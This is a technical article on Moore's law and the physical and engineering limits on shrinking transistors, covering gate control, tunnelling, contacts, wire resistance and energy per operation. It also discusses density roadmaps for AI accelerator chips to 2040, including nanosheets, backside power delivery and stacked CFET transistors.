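# Moore's law to 2040 and the future of AI chips

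## What Moore's law says and what is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a very small electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded Intel, published the first version of the forecast in 1965 and revised it in 1975. For decades each new generation of transistors was smaller, cheaper and faster than the last and used less power, and people came to use "Moore's law" for any of these improvements. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore's complaint that the term now covers almost anything in the industry that "when plotted on semi-log paper approximates a straight line".

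The improvements no longer happen together. Transistors still shrink, but slowly, and the newest ones are hardly cheaper than the previous generation. Yet each generation of AI chips delivers more computation per dollar. How far chips can improve by 2040 therefore depends on which improvement one measures.

### Moore's two forecasts

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast the number of components per chip that would make each component cheapest, which is smaller than the largest number anyone could build on a chip. Moore counted resistors and diodes as well as transistors. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each almost in inverse proportion to their number, because they share the same piece of silicon and the same package. As the chip becomes more complex, defects become more likely, so the yield (the share of chips that work) drops and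 the cost per component eventually rises. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 components in 1965 and found that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke this growth down by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Sixteen yearly doublings since 1959 had multiplied the number of components per chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Shrinking the lines was thus a minor part of the early progress. Moore saw no reason for the growth in chip area or the narrowing of lines to slow down, but designers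 had already removed most of the wasted space, and he thought removing the rest could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that by the end of the 1970s the doubling would take two years instead of one.

People today usually mean the two-year doubling when they refer to Moore's law. Moore attributed the popular figure of 18 months to his Intel colleague Dave House, who combined the two-year doubling with faster transistors to forecast computer performance.

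No principle of physics requires the doubling. It began as a line through a few data points and became the industry's timetable. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software at the same moment, and suppliers knew from the published pace when to have them ready. *Moore's law*, from the Belgian chip research centre Imec, calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, and McKenzie (2023), writing in *Physics World*, describes a roadmap that the industry imposed on itself. Better chips enlarged the market, and sales in the larger market paid for the next round of research and factories. A shortage of customers could therefore end the doubling, just as a physical limit could.

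### Why shrinking used to make chips faster

A transistor in a modern logic chip is a switch that controls the current through a short silicon channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. A third electrode, the gate, sits against the channel behind a thin insulator. When there is no voltage on the gate, an energy barrier in the channel blocks nearly all the electrons, and the switch is off. Applying a voltage to the gate lowers the barrier, and current flows freely once that voltage exceeds a level called the threshold voltage. Logic circuits pair two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when its input is high and one that conducts when it is low. One of the pair blocks the path from the power supply to ground, so the circuit uses energy mainly when its output changes. That energy is proportional to the square of the supply voltage times the circuit's capacitance, which is the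 amount of charge needed per volt of change.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how a MOSFET, a type of transistor, behaves when engineers divide all its dimensions and voltages by a factor k and multiply the concentration of the impurities that make its silicon conduct by k. The electric field inside stays the same, so the small transistor works like the large one. The team at IBM tested this with k = 5, thinning the gate insulator from 100 to 20 nanometres. After they rescaled both axes by five, the measured current-voltage curves of the two transistors matched closely.

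The benefit for a whole chip follows from the formula for power per area, which the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives as circuits per area × capacitance × clock frequency × voltage squared. A typical generation had k = 1.4. The last column below applies the formula to a chip whose voltage no longer falls.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
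|---|---|---|
| Circuits per area | × k² (double) | × k² (double) |
| Capacitance per circuit | ÷ k | ÷ k |
| Clock frequency | × k | × k |
| Energy per switching event | ÷ k³ | ÷ k |
| Power per area | unchanged | × k² (double) |

While the voltage fell, a manufacturer could double the number of transistors and run them 40% faster without making the chip hotter, an effect called Dennard scaling. Moore had noticed it in 1965, when he wrote that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit area.

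The 1974 paper also identified the weak point, leakage current. Electrons in a warm material vary in energy, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier of a transistor that is switched off. The spread of their energies depends only on temperature. Expressed as a voltage, it is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, however small the transistor. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage. Thresholds used to be around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. At 300 millivolts it would be a hundred thousand times larger.

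In the early 2000s leakage became a noticeable share of a chip's power, and threshold voltages stopped falling. Supply voltage had to stop falling too, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) dates the change to the 130-nanometre generation. Until then supply voltage had fallen in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, which gives 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres. Twenty years later Intel was still quoting the performance of its newest process at 0.75 and 1.1 volts.

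Chip designers had made the problem worse by roughly doubling clock frequencies each generation, when faster transistors alone provided a factor of 1.4. The power density of processors had grown some thirtyfold in two decades, and ordinary air cooling could remove only about 130 watts from a processor. By the mid-2000s clock speeds had almost stopped rising.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. That is true if all the transistors switch at an ever higher frequency. Transistor counts kept rising after 2006 because manufacturers stopped raising the frequency and used the additional transistors to put several processors side by side. Two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, since slower circuits can run at a lower voltage.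 But this helps only when the work can be split into parts that run at the same time.

### The parts of an AI accelerator

AI computation is unusually easy to split up, because training or running a neural network consists largely of multiplying and adding huge arrays of numbers, and most of those operations can run at the same time. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best-known examples, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are others. The usual measure of their speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication.

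A product sold as an AI chip contains several chips. The logic chip does the arithmetic and holds some SRAM, a fast memory built from the same kind of transistors. Stacks of separate memory chips beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold most of the numbers it works on. The package joins the chips, supplies them with power and carries signals between them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of the HBM, the most expensive component. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading logic chips and combines them with the memory. The finished assembly, called an accelerator, draws around 1,000 watts, several times the limit for an air-cooled processor in the 2000s.

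The division matters for any forecast because cheaper logic transistors lower only the logic chip's share of the price, and faster logic helps little if the memory cannot supply data fast enough.

### Node names and real dimensions

Manufacturers sell each generation of logic technology, or process node, under a name such as "3 nm", N2 or 18A. These names once referred to physical lengths. McKenzie writes that neighbouring transistors were no more than 10 micrometres apart on the "10 µm process" used for Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. Intel (2021) says node names stopped matching gate length in 1997. Manufacturers have since kept lowering the numbers independently of gate length, and no feature on a "2 nm" chip measures two nanometres.

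Two real dimensions give a better comparison. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that line up in rows like bricks. The contacted poly pitch (CPP), the distance from one transistor gate to the next, sets the width of a cell. It has to fit the gate itself, the insulating spacers beside it and the metal contact between two gates. The other dimension is the cell height. Multiplied together they give a unit of area, and the smaller that area, the more logic fits on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) lists the figures for Intel's recent nodes, here for the cells meant for high performance:

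| Node | CPP | Cell height | Height × CPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 60 nm | 408 nm | 24,480 nm² |
| Intel 4 | 50 nm | 240 nm | 12,000 nm² |
| Intel 3 | 50 nm | 240 nm | 12,000 nm² |
| Intel 18A | 50 nm | 180 nm | 9,000 nm² |

The "18A" stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres. If the names were lengths, the step from 7 to 1.8 would shrink a cell's area about fifteenfold, but the actual reduction was a factor of 2.7. The gates are no closer together in 18A than in Intel 4, so the whole gain between those two processes came from shorter cells. 18A-P, the improved version that Intel (2026) presented in June, keeps the same gate pitch and cell heights. TSMC's process names aren't lengths either. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives a gate pitch of 45 nanometres for the first of TSMC's "3 nm" processes, at that time the tightest that any contract manufacturer had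 reported.

Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's international roadmap, proposed in 2020 that companies replace node names with three numbers: the gate pitch, the pitch of the metal wires and the number of transistor layers. A "5 nm" chip would have become G48M36T1, but the industry kept its names.

### Four quantities under one name

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it "alive and well". Both could be right, because people use the phrase for at least four quantities that can change independently.

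Cell dimensions measure transistor density, the number of transistors per unit area. The number of transistors per package can grow even when density does not, because a manufacturer can add silicon. A lithography machine can expose only about 800 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single chip, but a package can hold several chips. Moore also foresaw this in 1965, when he suggested that large systems might be cheaper to build from smaller, separately packaged parts. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* anticipates a trillion transistors per package by the end of the decade.

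Cost per transistor is the closest of the four to Moore's original curve. It equals the cost of a finished wafer (the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips) divided by the number of working transistors on it. Computation per dollar, which buyers of AI chips care about most, depends on all of this and on the chip's design, the price of its memory and the seller's profit margin.

If a new node doubles transistor density but also doubles the cost of a wafer, cost per transistor does not change. If the manufacturer also joins two full-sized chips in a package that used to hold one, the package has four times as many transistors and costs four times as much. Computation per dollar would also stay flat unless the designers found a better use for the transistors, for instance by switching to shorter number formats. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic,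 so computation per dollar would roughly double even though cost per transistor stayed the same.

Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016, and Epoch AI calculates that it performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Computation per accelerator therefore rose about a hundredfold in six years, while doubling every two years would have produced an eightfold increase. Conversely, computation per dollar could stall while density kept rising if memory became expensive enough.

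All four can be compared against the same benchmark, a doubling every two years. Over the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040, that means seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase. A slower pace would reduce the increase sharply, to about 25-fold if each doubling took three years and about sevenfold if it took five.

A 128-fold increase in density alone would be extreme. The most compact cells of Intel's 18A are 160 nanometres high, so at a pitch of 50 nanometres each pair of transistors takes up 8,000 square nanometres. Dividing that area by 128 leaves about 62 square nanometres, a square less than 8 nanometres on a side, or roughly forty silicon atoms across. That square would have to hold two transistors with their gates, insulators and contacts.

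## Physical limits on shrinking a transistor

Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so transistors cannot shrink forever. Other problems appear long before a transistor's parts reach the size of atoms: the gate loses control of the current, electrons pass through barriers that should stop them, and contacts and wires have too much resistance. Each problem appears at a different size, and the first to appear limit how closely transistors can be packed.

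### Why a short gate needs a thin channel

When a transistor is off, its gate maintains an energy barrier in the channel. The drain sits at the supply voltage, and its electric field extends into the channel. This field fades before it reaches the barrier in a long channel, but in a short one it lowers the barrier and the transistor leaks current. Engineers call this effect drain-induced barrier lowering and usually tolerate up to 100 millivolts of it per volt on the drain.

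The drain's influence fades exponentially over a distance called the scale length, Λ. Suryavanshi, English and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Theory of Two-Dimensional Field Effect Transistors*, give the usual approximation:

Λ ≈ √(r × channel thickness × insulator thickness)

Here r is the permittivity of the channel divided by that of the gate insulator (permittivity measures how strongly a material polarises in an electric field). The gate must be about three scale lengths long. The value of r is 3 for silicon under silicon dioxide, the classic insulator. A channel 5 nanometres thick under 1 nanometre of oxide has a scale length of √15, or about 3.9, nanometres and needs a gate about 12 nanometres long. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), the logic chapter of the industry's international roadmap, projects that gate length will level off at that value.

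The formula explains why transistors changed shape. According to SemiWiki, a flat transistor, with one gate on top of thick silicon, stops working well at a gate length of about 30 nanometres. In 2011 Intel introduced the FinFET, whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the newer nanosheet transistor, the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets. Both have channels about 5 nanometres thick. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that 80 billion transistors, the number in Nvidia's H100, would waste 520 watts at the leakage reported for some flat transistors, but about 0.01 watts at the lowest leakage reported for FinFETs.

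Thinning the silicon further helps less and less. In 2024 Intel presented nanosheet transistors with gates only 6 nanometres long. Semiconductor Digest reports that gate control hardly improved once the silicon was thinner than 4 nanometres. Below 3 nanometres, electrons also moved more slowly, because they scattered off the rough surfaces of the sheet.

The formula fails for channels thinner than about 4 nanometres, because the drain's field then passes around the channel through the insulator. In simulations of transistors with a gate on each side of the channel, Suryavanshi and colleagues found that Λ settles at about 4/3 of the insulator's thickness, however thin the channel is. A 5-nanometre gate would need an insulator thinner than 1.1 nanometres. Even a channel three atoms thick therefore has a minimum gate length, about 4 nanometres in simulations at Imec.

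### Tunnelling through thin barriers

Electrons can cross a thin barrier without the energy to go over it. The probability of this tunnelling falls exponentially with the barrier's thickness, so it is negligible in a large transistor but grows quickly as the transistor shrinks.

The gate insulator reached this limit first. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a forecast that assumes transistors stop shrinking at roughly the size of an atom, lists published estimates of the smallest possible dimensions. An ideal layer of silicon dioxide must be at least 0.7 nanometres thick, and rough interfaces raise the practical minimum to 1.3 nanometres. In 2007 Intel switched to an insulator with a higher permittivity, which lets a thicker layer give the gate the same control over the channel. This helps much less in very thin channels, where the drain's influence on the channel depends on the insulator's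 physical thickness and hardly at all on its permittivity.

Electrons can also tunnel straight from source to drain. For a simple rectangular barrier the probability is roughly

exp(−2L√(2mΦ)/ħ)

where L is the barrier's length, Φ its height, m the effective mass of the electron in the material and ħ the reduced Planck constant. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass one fifth that of a free electron, each nanometre removed from L raises tunnelling about twelvefold. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, found that it becomes a major limit on performance at gate lengths below 8 nanometres. Their simulations also showed that straining the crystal or changing its orientation can make the electrons effectively heavier, which reduces the tunnelling.

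Theoretical estimates of the shortest usable silicon gate have changed little in decades. In 1997 *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors* put it at about 4 nanometres for memory cells. *Simulations of gated Si nanowires and 3-nm junctionless transistors* (2010) describes a simulated device that still switches with a gate of 3.1 nanometres around a wire 1.15 nanometres thick. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites an estimate of 4 to 5 nanometres based on thermal noise. Intel's 6-nanometre gates are already close to these values, but shorter gates alone do not make a chip much denser. Intel's were 45 nanometres apart, no closer than the gates in TSMC's first "3 nm" process.

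### The 60-millivolt floor

The leakage current over the barrier falls by a factor of exp(qV/kT) when the barrier rises by a voltage V, where q is the electron's charge, k Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. To reduce the current tenfold, the barrier has to rise by

(kT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.30 ≈ 60 mV

at room temperature, or 74 millivolts at 100 °C. That is the best case, in which the barrier follows the gate voltage exactly. TSMC reported 74 to 76 millivolts for experimental transistors in 2024, so better gate control can gain little more.

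This floor limits how far the supply voltage can fall. Reducing leakage a thousandfold takes at least 180 millivolts, and speed requires more. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 for low leakage and 0.3 for speed. TSMC's N2 process is already close to that minimum, with an efficient low-voltage range that Lammers puts below 0.6 volts.

In theory, logic can work at voltages as low as 2(kT/q) ln 2, or 36 millivolts. But at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Circuits also slow down sharply at low voltage, so they leak for longer during each operation. Studies of multipliers and other circuits have found that total energy is lowest at around 0.2 volts, well below the voltage a fast processor needs.

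The floor applies to any switch that works by raising a barrier against warm electrons, whatever its material. According to the 2020 roadmap, only a switch with a steeper response could keep reducing power after 2026. Most candidates for such a switch cannot match ordinary transistors at normal voltages.

### Random variation

A chip's voltage has to suit the worst of its billions of transistors, and smaller transistors differ more from one another. One cause is variation in the number of impurity atoms that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts. At a concentration of 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, a channel 100 nanometres long, 100 wide and 30 deep contains about 300 of them, and chance alone makes the number vary by about 6%. A channel 12 nanometres long, 20 wide and 5 thick contains 1.2 on average, and three in ten such channels contain none.

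Manufacturers avoid this by leaving the channel nearly free of impurities and setting the threshold voltage with layers of metal in the gate. These layers need space. *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM* (Gianfagna, 2024) reports that the usual layers did not fit at a gate length of 6 nanometres, so Intel had to set the threshold with fewer.

Variation in thickness is harder to avoid. Squeezing electrons into a thin sheet raises their lowest energy in proportion to 1/thickness², which shifts the threshold voltage. In a simple model of silicon, making the sheet one atomic layer too thin shifts the threshold by about 1 millivolt at a thickness of 5 nanometres, 4 millivolts at 3 nanometres and nearly 40 millivolts at 1.5 nanometres. A 40-millivolt shift changes the leakage more than fourfold.

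### Contacts and the distance between gates

Current enters and leaves the channel through metal contacts, where it crosses the boundary between metal and semiconductor. The resistance of this boundary is inversely proportional to its area, so halving a contact's length and width quadruples the resistance. The 2020 roadmap estimated that resistance in series with the channel, much of it from the contacts, already reduced transistors' current by 40% or more.

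Contacts therefore cannot shrink much, and they have to fit between the gates. Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, an analysis from Imec, arrive at nearly the same minimum gate pitch as the roadmap:

| Part of the gate pitch | IRDS | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| Contact | 14 nm | 16 nm |
| Two insulating spacers | 12 nm | 10 nm |
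| Total (CPP) | 38 nm | 36 nm |

Shrinking from the 50 nanometres of Intel's 18A to 36 would increase density by a factor of 1.4, while seven doublings by 2040 would require a factor of 128. Xi and colleagues find the same minimum for silicon and for channels a few atoms thick, although SemiWiki expects the thinner materials to allow about 30 nanometres. Xi and colleagues also modelled a 30-nanometre design, in which the metal touches only the edge of the channel, but doubt that a factory could make it.

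The spacers cannot become much thinner either. The gate and the contact on either side of a spacer form a capacitor that has to charge whenever the transistor switches, and a thinner spacer increases its capacitance. In the basic design that Xi and colleagues simulated, the total capacitance was about six times that of the channel alone.

### Resistance in narrow wires

A wire's resistance is its length times the resistivity of its metal, divided by its cross-sectional area. If all its dimensions halve, its resistance doubles and its capacitance halves. The signal delay depends on the product of the two, so it stays the same while the transistors around the wire get faster. If the wire's width and thickness halve but its length stays the same, its resistance quadruples and its delay increases about fourfold.

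Resistivity also rises in very narrow wires. An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres on average between collisions, according to Maeng, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects*. In a narrower wire, it hits the surfaces and the boundaries between crystal grains first. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) puts the start of the sharp rise in resistivity at a distance of 30 nanometres from one wire to the next.

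Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from spreading into the insulator, and the lining does not shrink with the wire. *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* (2020) assumes a lining 2.3 nanometres thick on each side and 3 nanometres thick at the bottom. In a wire 20 nanometres wide and 40 high, that leaves 71% of the cross-section for copper. With the same lining, a wire half as wide and half as high has only 46% left for copper.

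Ruthenium conducts worse than copper in bulk, but its electrons travel only 6.7 nanometres between collisions and it needs almost no lining. By the 2020 study's calculations, it could have lower resistance than copper in wires narrower than 21 nanometres. Maeng and colleagues screened 2,106 ruthenium compounds by computer and found 61 promising ones. Chemists have so far made 14 of them. A better metal would only postpone the problem, because a thinner wire of any metal has more resistance. The 2020 roadmap forecast that clock frequency would rise from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 3.5 in 2025 and then fall to 2.9 by 2034, mainly because of wire resistance and low supply voltages.

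### The energy of switching

A power supply that charges a capacitance C to a voltage V delivers a charge CV at voltage V, which takes an energy of CV². The capacitance stores half of this energy, and the resistance of the circuit turns the other half into heat. When the capacitance discharges, the stored half also becomes heat, so a full cycle turns CV² into heat however low the resistance is.

The basic circuit that Xi and colleagues simulated has a capacitance of about 0.05 femtofarads and runs at 0.7 volts. One cycle uses 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and moves about 220 electrons.

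Thermodynamics sets a much lower minimum. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which reduces the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, so they receive heat of at least

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

This is Landauer's limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. The simulated circuit uses about 8,500 times as much energy.

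Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. Thermal motion carries a bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT), which is one half if E is kT ln 2. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second has about 3 × 10²⁸ chances to fail in ten years. Keeping the expected number of errors below one requires a barrier of 66 kT, about 95 times Landauer's limit. The remaining factor of about 90 comes from charging and discharging the capacitance of the gate, contacts and wiring at a voltage that the 60-millivolt floor keeps high.

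### A bound on operations per joule

Ho and colleagues turned these limits into an estimate for whole processors. They considered CMOS, the paired-transistor logic that nearly all chips use, and 4-bit arithmetic, a very short number format that suits some AI work. Their model adds the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

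| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The estimate for the number of switches starts from a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch in any one operation. The upper end of the range allows for control circuits. The capacitance of today's wires is at the top of its range and has not changed noticeably since 2007. If every quantity is in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

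Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum efficiency by drawing values at random from these ranges. The geometric mean of their estimates was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the equivalent limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100, released in 2022, performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The central estimate is about 200 times higher, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

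Chips have since used up some of that room. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA accelerator as the most efficient at the time, with 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule. If efficiency has kept growing by 40% a year, the best chips of 2026 perform 4 to 5 × 10¹² operations per joule, still a factor of roughly 55 to 70 below the central estimate. At that pace, chips would reach it just before 2040.

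The central estimate is probably too generous. The model's shortest wires assume gates 2.5 nanometres apart, but contacts seem to require a spacing of about 36 nanometres. If wires stay at 190 nanometres, with today's capacitance and a supply of 0.6 volts, and an operation charges 300 of them, the same formula gives a limit of only about 11 times the H100's efficiency. The best chips of 2026 would then be within a factor of three or four of the limit and could reach it around 2030. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) similarly puts conventional CMOS about a factor of ten from its limits in low-level energy use. Using fewer switches and wires per operation would raise the limit again, so the limit depends heavily on how far designers can simplify the circuits around the arithmetic.

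The model also leaves out the energy used to fetch numbers from separate memory chips. Ho and colleagues estimate this energy at about 5 picojoules per bit, over thirty times their figure for a 16-bit operation.

### Fundamental and practical limits

Only some of these limits would survive a change of material or design.

| Limit | What sets it | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | Temperature | Reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits |
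| 60 millivolts per tenfold change | Temperature | A switch that does not rely on a barrier against warm electrons |
| Tunnelling | Thickness and height of the barrier, mass of the electrons | Heavier electrons, for a gain of a few nanometres |
| Gate control | Thickness of channel and insulator | Materials that still conduct well when a few atoms thick |
| Random variation | Small numbers of atoms | Channels without impurities, more uniform layers |
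| Contact resistance | Metals, semiconductors and layout in use | Better contacts, or transistors stacked on top of each other |
| Wire resistance | Cross-section and metal | Other metals, shorter connections |

Landauer's limit and the 60-millivolt floor follow from thermodynamics, and tunnelling follows from quantum mechanics. The limits set by contacts and wires depend much more on present engineering, yet they restrict density first. Gates that could work at 5 nanometres must still be spaced 36 nanometres apart. Stacking transistors would increase density without reducing the gate pitch, but it would concentrate more heat in the same area.

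The present design also limits energy efficiency far more than thermodynamics does. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts the 200-fold estimate and puts the remaining gain at about a hundredfold with current technology and about a millionfold with one that approached Landauer's limit.

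## Transistor density from 2026 to 2040: designs and roadmaps

Manufacturers can move gates only slightly closer together, so most further gains in density have to come from making logic cells shorter. They are doing this with channels made of stacked sheets, fewer wires across each cell and power wiring on the back of the chip. They hope to later place the two kinds of transistor in a cell on top of each other. Chips with stacked sheets and power wiring on the back are already on sale, but no manufacturer has announced when it will mass-produce stacked transistors.

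### Nanosheet transistors

A logic cell has one row of n-type transistors and one row of p-type transistors, and its height must fit both rows and the gap between them. All the fins on a FinFET chip are equally tall, so a designer who needs more current has to add fins side by side, which makes the cell taller. Nanosheets are stacked vertically, so three take up no more area than one. Designers can also make the sheets wider to carry more current or narrower to save power, as the guide *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains.

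To make the sheets, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into narrow stacks and dissolves the silicon-germanium. It then coats every exposed surface with insulator and fills the gaps with metal. The narrow gaps leave little room for the metal layers that normally set the threshold voltage.

Imec's September 2026 article *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a way to shift a transistor's threshold voltage without taking up space. Lanthanum atoms at the boundary between two layers of the gate insulator form small electric dipoles, which shift the threshold. If the factory deposits lanthanum on top of the finished insulator, the atoms reach the boundary only at temperatures that would damage stacked transistors. If it deposits them directly at the boundary, it damages the insulator when it removes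 them from the transistors that do not need them. In 2026 Imec instead put the lanthanum on a thin first layer of the upper insulator, heated it mildly and then added the rest of that insulator. This lowered the threshold voltage by a small but consistent amount, about 30 millivolts.

Samsung was the first to manufacture nanosheet transistors, in 2022. Intel introduced them with its 18A process in 2025, and TSMC started volume production of its N2 process in the last quarter of that year. According to Tom's Hardware, N2 fits 15% more transistors per area than N3E, a version of the previous generation, for a mixture of circuits, and up to 20% more for logic alone. Closer gates probably did not contribute to this, because Imec gives a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres for the N2 generation, while TSMC's first "3 nm" process already had 45.

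### Fewer wires across each cell

The lowest wires on a chip run parallel to the rows of cells at a regular spacing called the metal pitch. Engineers measure the height of a cell by the number of wires, or tracks, that fit across it. Imec's typical N2 cell has six tracks at a pitch of 22 nanometres, which makes it 132 nanometres high. With five tracks it would be 110 nanometres high, and logic would be 20% denser without any finer features on the chip.

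Imec names two ways to remove tracks. A self-aligned gate contact can sit directly above the channel without touching the source or drain if it is misplaced, so the cell no longer needs extra height beside the channel. Buried power rails move the supply wires from the edges of the cell to below the transistors. A design called the forksheet also narrows the gap between the rows of n-type and p-type transistors by placing an insulating wall between them. According to a forum post on SemiWiki, the forksheet should arrive in the last generation of nanosheets.

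Shorter cells have room only for narrower sheets, which carry less current, and they have fewer places where wires can reach their inputs and outputs. If the wiring becomes too crowded, the design software has to leave empty silicon between cells, which reduces the area saved.

### Power from the back of the chip

In most chips, power enters at the top and passes through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors. The upper wires are thick, but the lower ones are narrow and lose part of the voltage as heat. They also take up space that signal wires could use.

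Backside power delivery puts the power wires and signal wires on opposite sides of the transistors. The factory builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, and removes nearly all of the original silicon from the back. It then builds the power wires on the exposed side. These can be much coarser than signal wires, which lowers their resistance. SemiWiki gives pitches of 65 to 160 nanometres for the first generation.

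Intel already sells chips with PowerVia, its version of backside power, which is part of 18A. PowerVia brings power up to the transistors' contacts. TSMC's Super Power Rail connects directly to the source and drain from below, which is harder to make but saves more area. TSMC will introduce it with A16, which is essentially N2 with backside power. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists A16 as 7 to 10% denser than N2P, an improved N2. A16 is also 8 to 10% faster at the same power, or uses 15 to 20% less power at the same speed, so backside power improves energy use more than density.

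Bonding and thinning bend and stretch the wafer, but the connections from the back must still line up with structures a few tens of nanometres wide. Thinning also removes the thick silicon that used to spread heat away from busy parts of the chip. TSMC therefore does not put backside power in every process. Phone chips will mostly use cheaper processes that deliver power from the front, while A16 and its successor A12 are for high-power data-centre chips.

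### Transistors on top of each other

A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, places the n-type transistor above the p-type one, or the reverse. Stacking them saves less than half the floor space, because the lower transistor needs vertical connections that pass beside the upper one. Imec expects CFETs to reduce cell height from 5.5 tracks in the A10 generation to three, which would make logic 1.8 times as dense at the same pitches. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives a gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times over nanosheets. Intel has reported that its experimental CFETs shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50%, equivalent to a density gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

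Imec and its partners are developing two ways to make CFETs. To make a monolithic CFET, the factory forms both transistors from one tall stack of layers in a single sequence of steps. It has to etch, coat and selectively remove materials deep inside a structure much taller than it is wide. To make a sequential CFET, it patterns the upper and lower transistors separately. The individual steps are easier, but the factory has to do some critical ones twice and flip the wafer twice. Each flip distorts the wafer, so the connections between front and back are hard to align. Imec considers the monolithic method the fastest route to production unless alignment improves.

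Heat makes both methods harder. Factories form ordinary transistors at high temperatures before they add any metal. In a CFET, the second transistor needs similar heat after the first is in place, and the first has to survive it. The SemiWiki post describes this as a materials problem that better printing machines will not solve.

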